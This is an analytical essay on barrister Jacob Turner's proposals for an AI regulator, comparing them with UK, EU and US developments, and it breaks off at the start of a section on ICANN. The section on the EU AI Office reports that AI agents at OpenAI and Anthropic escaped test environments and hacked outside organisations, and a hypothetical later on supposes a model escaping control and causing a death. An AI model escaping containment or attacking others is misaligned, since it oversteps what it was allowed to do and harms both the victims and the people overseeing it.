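# Jacob Turner's proposals for an AI regulator and international AI institutions

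## Why Turner wants public institutions before rules, and distrusts company codes

Jacob Turner is an English barrister who specialises in the law of artificial intelligence (AI). His book *Robot Rules: Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2018, proposes that governments first set up public bodies able to make rules for AI, nationally and internationally, and then decide what the rules should be. In 2016 Turner was an assistant to Lord Mance, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, and helped him prepare a ten-minute speech on regulating AI. Turner (2019) recalls that two years later the speech had become a book of several hundred pages.

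He has since advised both regulators and the companies they regulate. Fountain Court Chambers, his barristers' chambers in London, lists among his clients a part of the UK government, a Middle Eastern country drafting AI regulations, and INTERPOL, which wanted ethics guidance for police forces. He has also advised a large car maker on its AI ethics policy, and defended the first AI company that Britain's data protection regulator investigated for alleged algorithmic bias.

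*Robot Rules* deals with three problems: who answers for harm that AI causes, whether AI systems should ever hold rights, and how they should make moral choices. Its later chapters cover the regulator, then controls on the people who build AI and on the systems themselves. Turner spends much of his first chapter on what "AI" should mean in law, because people cannot obey a rule if they cannot tell what it covers. He uses Nevada as a warning. In 2011, the state's legislation on self-driving cars defined AI as the use of computers to make a machine mimic human behaviour, a definition broad enough to include a headlight that switches itself on at dusk. Legislators dropped the wording in 2013.

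Turner's definition of AI, which Dent-Spargo (2019) reproduces in *Robot Rules Review*, covers any man-made thing that can make choices by weighing one option against another. He offers it for regulation only. It rests on a distinction between automation and autonomy, which he explained in a January 2019 lecture at Queen's Law, the law faculty of Queen's University in Canada. An automated system follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, so a patient investigator can trace every result back to a human decision. An autonomous system pursues a goal by a route that nobody set, without acting at random. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, it made a move that expert onlookers took for an error but that proved, hours later, to be the winning one. Older "expert systems", which apply rules that people wrote by hand,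 fall outside his definition.

The distinction matters because liability law depends on the same kind of tracing. A court looks for the person whose act caused the harm, and an independent choice by somebody else can break the chain of causation. Turner thinks a sufficiently independent AI system could break it too, leaving no person clearly liable for the damage. Judges could stretch existing doctrines for a while, but he expects those doctrines to stop working eventually. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when a self-driving car crashes, then lets the insurer pursue whoever was at fault, which postpones the difficult question of who that is. Dent-Spargo found this case for new law convincing, but noted that the book gives little room to the view that existing law could adapt step by step.

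### From Asimov's laws to the question of who writes them

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. In 1942 Isaac Asimov imagined machines that may not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. He wanted the laws to fail because the failures gave him stories. Turner points to some gaps in them, such as the lack of guidance for a robot when two people give it contradictory orders or someone orders it to steal. He thinks it is more important to ask who should write the rules than to propose a better list. The abstract of his May 2018 Oxford lecture (Turner 2018, *Robot Rules*) proposes designing the institutions first and then letting them make the rules.

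At Queen's Law, he said such an institution must have legitimacy and competence. Legitimacy means that people trust it, in whatever political system it operates. Competence means that it understands the technology well enough to write rules that fit, and has the means to enforce them. He said technology companies skip the stage of setting up such an institution, as do governments that go straight to publishing a list of six or twenty-three principles.

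Turner's best example of lawmakers lacking competence is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law of 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legislators took those words almost unchanged from a 1995 directive, written when automated decisions relied on decision trees and hand-written rules. A neural network has no such logic to report because it computes with numerical weights, and even its designers struggle to explain the results in human terms. The requirement therefore gives engineers nothing definite to do, even though elected politicians passed it.

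Turner does not want to leave rule-making to judges either. Court cases arrive in whatever order people happen to sue, and in *Why we need robot rules* he warns that rules made this way may be haphazard and contradictory. He wants governments to set the rules together with companies, academics, lawyers and the public, without giving companies the final say.

It is hard to settle an institution's powers, staff and budget without some idea of the rules it will enforce. A body that licenses models looks quite different from one that hears complaints. Turner partly answers this difficulty with a comparison he made for another purpose. He found that the main codes then in circulation largely agreed, and that all of them, including a set Singapore had released two days before his lecture, asked for AI decisions to be explainable or transparent. If the broad aims are common ground, a government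 knows roughly what its new body is for, though much work remains to make those aims precise and enforceable. Dent-Spargo, otherwise an admirer, wished the book had made a few concrete recommendations.

### The company codes and the Partnership on AI

Between 2016 and 2018, the industry wrote most of the rules for AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published principles for AI in June 2016, and Microsoft published a book-length statement in January 2018. Google published its own principles in June 2018, a few months after employees protested its work for the Pentagon in an open letter. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) cites a count of 84 such statements issued by companies and civil society groups worldwide by 2019.

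Turner's main example is the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, IBM and other technology companies founded in 2016 and which non-profit groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union later joined. It is a form of self-regulation, in which companies or their associations write and police their own rules, which have no legal force. Turner raised four objections at Queen's Law. He said that principles such as "AI should do good and not harm" are so general that nobody can say what they require. He also said that they are partly virtue signalling, meant to tell the public and governments not to worry. His third objection was that companies hope a code of their own will keep governments from writing one they like less. Finally, he argued that self-regulation has often proved unsustainable and ended in a public backlash. This last objection is the weakest, because he gave no example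 of an industry where that had happened.

The book is a little more measured. In a note to chapter 7, Turner records that the Partnership's board had six members from companies and six from non-profits, but he still doubts that it would seriously challenge the large firms. His doubt was reasonable. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership, saying it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes. The Partnership has continued, and in 2023 it published guidance, again voluntary, for companies that release large models.

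Turner did find one development encouraging. The Partnership on AI (2018) announced in October 2018 that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had become its first member from China. Three months later Turner cited this as evidence that China took AI regulation more seriously than many people in the West assumed. By June 2020 Baidu, the only Chinese member according to the Indian government portal IndiaAI, had left. The Partnership's director said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to resume membership in 2021, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020), though the headline suggests that political tensions may have been the reason. In either case, Baidu's membership of a voluntary group was weak evidence of the Chinese state's intentions. Turner had better evidence available in China's 2017 plan for AI, which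 included an ambition to lead in regulating it.

Google's principles support Turner's case better than the Partnership does. The 2018 version included a promise not to build AI for weapons, which Google removed in February 2025. The promise was fairly specific, but Google could remove it without breaking any law or getting an outside body's agreement.

Industry can still influence the principles when a public body writes them. In the book, Turner's section on why public bodies, not private companies, should formulate the principles is followed by one on impartiality and regulatory capture. Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It is easier than usual in AI because most of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them. A regulator that hires for competence will often hire from the firms it supervises,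 so Turner's requirements of competence and impartiality can conflict.

Professional regulation is one way to ease that tension, and Turner has returned to it since. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) summarises an article in which he and Tristan Goodman, who works on AI policy, compare AI developers with doctors, lawyers and airline pilots. All do complex work that outsiders cannot easily check, and their mistakes can hurt the public. The article calls for a kind of Hippocratic oath, mandatory training, and sanctions for those who break the rules. The sanctions separate this from a company code, because a developer could refuse an employer's instruction by citing a duty that the employer had not written and could not waive.

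### Genetically modified food as a test of public trust

Turner's second case, about legitimacy, is genetically modified food. He told his audience at Queen's Law that it is ordinary in the United States but practically absent from Europe, where growers have a single licensed crop, in Spain. He attributes the difference to how each side handled its introduction. By his account, campaigners in Europe dominated the debate in the 1970s and persuaded the public, without scientific evidence, that the food was dangerous. In America, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent the same decade educating people and involving them through citizens' juries and consultation panels. Americans trusted the rules when they came, and 78 percent of US corn now comes from modified seed. Turner concludes that AI also needs public trust before rules.

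The European half of the contrast is accurate, though limited. By October 2015, according to the press report Turner cites, more than half of EU countries had moved to ban growing genetically modified crops.

Turner's dates seem less reliable. Biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another in the early 1970s, but the first food from a modified plant, a tomato that softened slowly, didn't reach American shops until 1994, two years after the FDA set out its policy on such foods. Europe's dispute over modified food grew later still, after shipments of modified American soya arrived in 1996. In the 1970s, Americans were debating laboratory safety. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for gene-splicing experiments, and in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of lay residents whether Harvard should be allowed to carry out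 such work. The Cambridge panel looks a lot like the citizens' juries Turner described, but it was convened by the city rather than the FDA and dealt only with research. The FDA held public meetings on modified food in 1999, when farmers were already growing modified corn and soya on a large scale.

His corn figure is too low, unless the software that transcribed the lecture misheard him. The US Department of Agriculture, whose statistics he cites in the book, put the share at about 92 percent of the corn area in 2018. Even this higher figure is poor evidence of public trust. It measures what farmers chose to plant, and most American corn goes into animal feed and fuel, so we can infer little from it about what shoppers were content to eat.

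Other explanations fit the timing better. In March 1996, months before the soya arrived, the British government conceded that "mad cow disease" had probably passed to people through beef. It had assured the public for years that beef was safe, so Europeans had new reason to doubt authorities who called a food harmless. Labelling also matters. The EU made producers label modified ingredients, which let shoppers refuse them and gave supermarkets a reason to stop selling them. American producers had no such duty, so many people ate modified food without knowing it. In his notes, Turner also cites research on cultural and psychological differences in how people judge the risk.

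The beef scandal supports Turner's general claim that a technology depends on the standing of the body that vouches for it, although the regulators' record mattered there, not whether they had consulted anyone early. The labelling explanation is more awkward for him, since it suggests that Americans accepted modified food partly because they did not notice it. He also does not mention in the lecture that the United States created no new institution for biotechnology. In 1986 the federal government decided that existing agencies could handle it under existing laws. If America is the success story, its success supports the incremental approach that *Robot Rules* rejects. The case therefore shows that trust matters, but it cannot show that governments gain it through new institutions or citizens' juries.

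### When company leaders ask for binding law

Turner expected companies to use voluntary codes to avoid government intervention, but in 2026 the leaders of some of the largest AI companies were asking for it. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for the industry to improve its systems more slowly. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), mentions that Anthropic's past support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture.

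At the end of November, Amodei (2026) followed it with a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks, submit to outside testing, and admit evaluators into their laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes these evaluators as having access like an employee's. The government could block dangerous training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz calls this kind of provision a speed limit, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Amodei does not want a general pause.

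The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*). In September he had asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That month he had also dismissed fears about AI as "becoming a panic" in an interview with CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In October he had criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would in time cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups (24/7 Wall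 St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

The mechanism he fears is real. Audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same for any company, so they burden small companies more. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold covers more firms each year. Anthropic has also adopted some of its proposed rules voluntarily, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. None of this proves that Amodei is acting in bad faith or that the rules are bad, since a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still protect the public. The plan would also bind Anthropic, and a government with the power to block training could block Anthropic's.

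Sacks, though, would have developers see to safety themselves, which is the self-regulation Turner objected to in the first place. Both men worry about capture, but Turner treats it as a problem to solve in designing the regulator, while Sacks treats it as a reason to reject the regulation. Timothy Noah is closer to Turner. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues for regulation but against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Events have gone against Turner's view of the companies' motives, at least for those that now ask for statutes. But his question about who writes the rules has become more pressing, because a captured statute is harder to undo than a company code.

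Like Turner, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, starts with institutions rather than rules, but she wants private firms to do much of the regulating. She argues that most work on AI governance concerns the content of rules and neglects what she calls legal infrastructure, the institutions and processes that produce rules and put them into effect. Her most distinctive proposal is a system of regulatory markets, in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses private firms to act as regulators. AI companies must buy the services of one of these firms, which compete to find better and cheaper ways of reaching the required results. The government supervises the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of any that fails.

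Under Hadfield's scheme, private regulators could attract experts with salaries that a ministry cannot pay, and could drop a method that had stopped working without waiting for a legislature. But the companies would choose and pay their own regulators, and they have an obvious reason to choose lenient ones. Before the 2008 crash, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage debt while collecting fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. The scheme therefore depends on a government agency that can recognise poor regulation, so it still needs the competent public body Turner demands, though with a narrower job.

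In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly also proposed a national registry that would help such an agency learn the job. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and disclose, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into each model, which tests they had run, and what they knew of its abilities and risks. Models would not have to pass any test to be registered. The registry is meant to show officials what companies are building, and Hadfield hopes its staff could become the core of a later regulator if evidence showed that one was needed. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so the government could quickly take a dangerous model out of use by suspending its registration.

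## A single regulator across industries, and what Britain and the EU built

Most countries regulate technology by sector. One agency approves medical devices, another supervises banks, and a third decides whether a new car may go on sale. Turner thinks AI needs a single regulator that sets AI rules for all sectors. He also wants legislatures, rather than courts, to make new AI law. Britain has so far kept to its sector regulators, while the EU has built a central office to handle part of AI regulation.

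In the chapter on building a regulator, Turner begins his case for a single body and cross-industry rules with the shift from narrow to general AI, then moves on to the need for general principles. In the book's opening chapter, he defines narrow AI as suited only to the task its designers had in mind, such as translation, and general AI as a system that could pursue an unlimited range of goals and set new ones for itself. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. In 2018 he placed the great majority of existing systems near the narrow end and expected them to move toward the general end, perhaps faster as they learned to upgrade themselves.

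Sector regulators cope well with narrow systems. The health regulator can oversee software that only reads X-rays, and no other regulator needs to understand it. But suppose a company trains one general-purpose model and sells access to a British hospital, a bank and a car maker. The hospital uses it to suggest diagnoses, so the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is involved. The bank uses it to screen loan applications, which the Financial Conduct Authority oversees. The car maker builds it into driving software that the Vehicle Certification Agency has to approve.

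These bodies overlap with others that cover every sector. The Information Commissioner's Office regulates the use of personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can act against discrimination, so the bank may answer to three regulators about one loan decision. Their demands can conflict. Data protection law limits how much information the bank can hold about applicants, but the bank may need to know their ethnicity to check whether the model treats them fairly.

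The gaps are more serious. If the model has a flaw that produces errors in all three places, each regulator sees only the errors in its own field and can act only against the hospital, the bank or the car maker. None of them supervises the company that trained the model, which is best placed to fix it. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British laws apply to AI mainly once it is in use, and regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a release they think too dangerous. Some uses, including much of the work of central government departments, have no sector regulator. In such places, general laws on data protection and equality often fail to protect people or give them a way to seek redress, according to a legal analysis by the data rights agency AWO reported in Computer Weekly.

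Defenders of sector regulation reply that the harm AI can do depends on how it is used. A chatbot's mistake is a nuisance in a clothes shop but can kill somebody in a hospital, so a single rule would be too strict for the shop or too lax for the hospital. A medical regulator also knows how often doctors misread scans, which a new AI agency would have to learn. *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2024, called the sectoral approach right.

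Turner came closest to answering the complaint about overlap in a 2023 Law Gazette article with Tristan Goodman. They point out that overlapping schemes are normal. Financial regulators in Britain supervise both firms and some of the people who work in them, and customers who lose money can still sue. They want the same for AI, with separate rules for the technology, the companies and the individuals. This meets the complaint, but only by accepting that sector regulators will stay, which makes Turner's cross-industry body less ambitious than it first sounds.

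A single regulator would still have a job that nobody else does, which is to oversee the AI models themselves. Turner's prediction about general systems has held up well, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) now distinguishes the most advanced AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes. That generality is a good reason to give one body that job, but a weaker reason for the same body to decide how a hospital should use the models, because that decision requires the same medical knowledge however general the software is.

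### Statutes instead of court cases

Turner prefers legislation because, as he argues in *Why we need robot rules*, a test case is rarely a good way to make new policy, especially on an ethical question that affects the whole of society. One example he gives is whom a driverless car should protect when it cannot avoid a collision, a question on which Germany's transport ministry has issued guidance to car makers. A judge deciding it after a crash would hear from the victim and the manufacturer, but probably not from cyclists, disabled passengers or rival firms, whom the ruling would also affect.

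Judge-made rules also tend to arrive late. Turner borrows the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principle that people should be able to know the law before they act. He uses it to argue for clear definitions, but it is also an argument against case law, because the parties to a new kind of dispute learn the rule only after the damage is done. The problem is worse in common-law countries such as England, where a higher court's ruling binds later courts, than in civil-law countries such as France, where judges work from codes. Even Lord Neuberger, who led the UK Supreme Court until 2017, found Turner's choice of legislation convincing in his foreword to *Robot Rules*.

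Turner would accept either amendments to existing laws or entirely new ones. But legislatures can decline to act, and if someone then sues over a faulty AI system, a judge has to decide the case even if no statute covers it. So when legislators are slow, AI is often left to case law, whether or not anyone chose that.

### Britain's regulators and its AI Security Institute

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply, in their own fields, five broad principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. The government did not create an AI regulator or put the principles into law. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British policy, describes the approach as light-touch regulation at the point of use, without direct rules for the technology or the infrastructure behind it.

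By February 2026, at least 13 regulators had remits that touched AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none dealt only with AI. Regulators warned Parliament that month that more legal powers alone would not be enough. According to the article, closer cooperation and more money are needed. This complicates the case for a new body, which would compete with existing regulators for scarce specialists.

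The British government did create one new institution, the AI Safety Institute, which it founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Like most such institutes, AISI is a government body that tests and studies advanced models but has no power to make or enforce rules. It tests models with their developers' agreement. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, says it employs more than a hundred technical experts.

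Those agreements have not always worked smoothly. In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some models before release. Access seems to have improved since. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. In another evaluation, the institute found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours.

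In Turner's terms, AISI has the expertise that competence requires but no means of enforcement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that under voluntary cooperation, the institute may not see a model before release or hear about an incident, and a company need not act if it disagrees with the institute's view that a model is unsafe. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to stop a deployment and weak protection for whistleblowers.

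In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the new Labour government promised to fill some of these gaps. It said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill. Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed his own. His *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) explains that the bill's first clause would create an AI Authority to monitor and evaluate how well the whole regulatory framework works. The Authority would resemble Turner's cross-industry body in scope, but a peer's own bill seldom becomes law without government support.

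The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, made the fullest official case for such a body. It took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings before publishing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee calls the law "patchy and confused" and objects that no single body coordinates the many regulators. It also thinks powerful developers can too easily pass liability to the customers who use their systems, although those customers are often less able to spot the risks.

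The committee wants an AI bill and a single, independent regulator established by statute. The regulator would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish companies that broke the rules. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, sets out the rest of the scheme:

- Riskier systems would carry heavier duties, and those posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
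- Every company in the supply chain would have to check for risks, in proportion to its role and the gravity of the danger.
- Some uses would be illegal, such as subliminal manipulation and software that infers people's emotions. So would very powerful systems that risk causing widespread, serious harm, including by escaping human control.
- Parliament would put broad principles in the statute and leave the detail to codes of practice, which officials can update more quickly.

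This is close to Turner's 2018 proposal for a public body with legal force, a remit across industries and a foundation in legislation. Dividing the rules between statute and codes also helps with the weakness he found in the GDPR, where legislators fixed wording that the technology then outgrew. But officials would make many of the important choices in codes that Parliament might barely debate.

The government's formal reply was due on 14 November. It had still not appeared on 1 December, when the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained to the prime minister about the delay. Five days later, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, responded informally on television. He rejected a new law for the most advanced AI and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one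 country could pass’* (2026) reports that his main worry was that Britain might lose access to the best models, which American companies build. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

Reynolds's first worry has some basis, because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU and a company could afford to leave it. But he overstates it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and the EU already does so for its own market. The fear about AISI is more persuasive, because companies may speak less freely to testers who can fine them. Britain deals with a similar problem in aviation by keeping air accident investigators separate from the airline regulator, and it could likewise keep AISI separate from a future AI regulator.

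Other ministers have sounded readier to act. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" and made an argument much like Turner's. Parliament's early child labour laws achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history supports Turner's view that rules need a competent institution behind them, but it doesn't quite support his order of work, since the 1833 Act both limited children's hours and created the inspectors.

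According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers also proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This discretion is compatible with Reynolds's refusal to make testing compulsory, but it is far from Turner's design because the power would belong to the government of the day rather than to a body with its own duties and expertise.

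### The EU AI Office

The EU went further than Britain by writing a single law for AI in all industries. The AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, divides enforcement and gives the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, the job of supervising general-purpose models. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform many tasks. All their developers must keep technical documents, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

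The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has to ask a company or a minister for help to do any of this.

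OpenAI and Anthropic may become the Office's first serious test. During the summer, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October, the Office sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened any investigations.

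The Act may not cover the two breaches, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing, before any sale. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Office will have strong powers over models on the market but little power over the laboratories where some of the risks arise. The Commons business committee found the same gap in Britain, where no law controls how developers train, contain or use a model internally.

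The Office meets several of Turner's conditions. It is a public body with powers granted by elected legislators, and it supervises models regardless of which industry buys them. The Act's history also bears out his prediction about general AI. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, as ChatGPT drew attention to the omission.

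In other respects the EU departed from Turner's design. He recommends setting up the regulator before writing the rules, but the EU began writing rules nearly three years before it set up the Office. The Office is also less independent than the regulator that Britain's human rights committee wants, because it sits inside the Commission, which both promotes and polices European AI companies. That exposes it to political pressure as well as the regulatory capture that Turner warns about.

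The largest departure is that national and sector authorities enforce much of the Act. Under the 2024 text, the authorities for medical devices would oversee the hospital's diagnostic software, and the national financial supervisor would oversee the bank's credit scoring. The car would stay mostly under separate vehicle safety laws. The AI Office would supervise the model that all three had bought, but could supervise a finished product built on it only in some cases, such as when the same company made both. The EU has in effect combined the two positions, with a central body for models and specialists for their uses. This answers the strongest objection to a single regulator, but unless the authorities share what they learn, they could still mistake a flaw in the model for three unrelated errors.

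*From Turing to Tomorrow* similarly recommends a flexible British regulator for the development of the most advanced AI, not for everything that uses it. This regulator would be smaller than the one Turner proposes, but it would fill the gap that existing regulators cannot.

### A licence for AI developers

Turner and Goodman take a different approach in their 2023 article, which proposes regulating the people who build AI. They argue that the debate has focused on countries and companies, although individuals choose a system's design, data and training. They point out that some important professions, such as surgery, require a licence to practise. The idea develops a part of *Robot Rules* that also discusses a global professional body and a driver's licence for members of the public who use AI.

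A licensing scheme has to define the profession it covers, which is hard for AI because developers come from mathematics, physics, engineering and many other fields. Turner and Goodman borrow their solution from financial services, where job titles vary and roles keep changing, so British regulators look at what a person does rather than their title or degree. The article therefore defines an AI professional as "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business". Anyone paid for the work would count, including a salaried employee of a non-profit.

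The definition is hard to evade by renaming a job, but it covers many people. A bank analyst who adapts a bought model to sort customer complaints arguably develops an AI system in the course of business. Turner noted in his earlier article that the line between designers and users was fading, and wrote that the work was more like training a dog than writing code. But an unpaid programmer who releases a powerful model for anyone to download would need no licence. Financial regulation avoids some of these problems by listing specific functions and reserving the strictest checks for senior ones. An AI scheme would probably need a similar list.

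In the Law Gazette, Turner and Goodman answer the objection that licensing would slow growth by arguing that its benefits would outweigh the costs. Professionals would gain status and ethical guidance. Firms that employed them could offer customers some assurance that their systems work as society expects, which would encourage more people to use AI. Britain could then compete on quality instead of joining a race to the bottom. As evidence, they cite the international reputation of British lawyers and accountants, who work under strict regulation.

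The reply is plausible, but the article doesn't estimate the costs or the benefits. It also says that professional services make up 80 percent of Britain's GDP, but that figure fits the whole service sector, including shops, schools and hospitals. Licensing usually makes entering a profession slower and more expensive, and skilled AI developers can move abroad more easily than solicitors trained in English law. A British licence would not bind the developers in California who build most of the models that British hospitals and banks buy, unless other countries recognised it or adopted their own.

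## Turner's case for international rules, and his models in internet names and space law

Like a British licence, other national rules stop at the border. In *Robot Rules*, Turner gives three reasons for making rules above the national level. National borders are arbitrary, uncertainty about the rules is costly, and companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving an activity to the country whose rules are weakest or cheapest to follow. At Queen's Law he added that, because most countries had no AI rules in January 2019, governments could still agree on common ones without first undoing their own.

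### Borders, uncertainty and arbitrage

A company can train a model in Texas, run it in Ireland and sell it to a clinic in Kenya. It may even be impossible to link a harmful system to any one country, as the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman warned in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021).

Internet lawyers said much the same in the 1990s. They argued that online activity happens in every country at once, so one country's rules spill over into all the others, and that internet users could write better rules themselves. The American legal scholar Jack Goldsmith set out and rejected these claims in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He replied that people online are still in some country and that governments had long dealt with harm from abroad.

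His reply mostly works for AI too. Data centres and customers have physical locations, and the EU regulates American developers by controlling access to its market. But regulators cannot use market rules to recall a model that people have already downloaded. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, made this point about the Chinese model DeepSeek in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*.

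On the cost of differing rules, Turner's example was Brexit, which threatened new trade barriers as Britain left the EU's common standards. AI now has examples of its own. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue establishes that its newest model has escaped its control and caused a death. It trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells it in California, New York and the EU. It now has three reports to file:

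| Law | Time allowed | Latest report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 9 a.m., Thursday 4 March | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 10 days after learning that the model was involved in a death | Thursday 11 March | EU AI Office |
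| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Tuesday 16 March | Office of Emergency Services |

The ten days come from a voluntary code that the European Commission published in 2025. The Act itself requires only reporting "without undue delay". If the incident still threatened someone's life, California would require the company to alert a public safety authority within 24 hours. If the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the European code would allow two days.

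The definitions differ as well. If thieves copied the model's weights and nobody was hurt, the code would require a report within five days, but California's law would require none. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU's threshold for the strictest duties but not the threshold in either state.

A company this large can meet the deadlines by sending everyone a report on the second day. The definitions are harder to deal with, because staff have to work out which law covers what during an emergency. The penalties also give the company a reason to put Europe first. A missed report could cost up to $1 million in California, or in New York for a first violation, but up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the EU, or $600 million for this company. Turner is right that differing rules create a burden, though in this case it looks modest.

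Turner's evidence on arbitrage concerns governments as much as companies. At a talk he attended, one of the people behind Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars said that Britain had hurried partly to beat Germany and attract car makers. Turner also expects a small jurisdiction, perhaps a tax haven such as the Cayman Islands, to be the first to make AI systems legal persons that can own property and be sued. Courts elsewhere might have to recognise them. English courts once recognised an Indian temple's rights over an artefact taken from it, because a temple can be a legal person in India.

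Arbitrage is harder when a law applies wherever a product is sold. A developer that moved its head office from San Francisco to Dubai would still have to submit its reports to the EU as long as it sold there. Companies may also apply a large market's rules everywhere because a single version of a product is cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* lists this "Brussels Effect", along with Californian and Chinese equivalents, among the ways one government's rules can spread without a treaty. But a developer can still train in a lax country and sell in a strict one, because training needs no local customers. The Brussels Effect also fails Turner's test of legitimacy, because Kenyans affected by European rules had no vote on them.

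### Why countries might agree

Turner thinks countries have selfish reasons to cooperate. A government that regulates early wants others to copy its rules, so that its own companies are not at a disadvantage. He thought China had recognized this. It hosted the first meeting of an International Organization for Standardization committee on AI standards, whose first chair came from the Chinese company Huawei. He compared China's ambitions with the influence that the United States gained after the Second World War by designing the international monetary system.

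This explains why governments want others to adopt their rules, but not why they would accept anyone else's. To explain why they would, Turner uses two case studies, internet names and outer space.

### ICANN and the list that everyone shares

Computers find websites using a single list called the root zone, which contains endings such as .com and .uk and the servers responsible for each. If rival lists circulated, the same address could lead to different sites. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body registered in California, coordinates these names worldwide.

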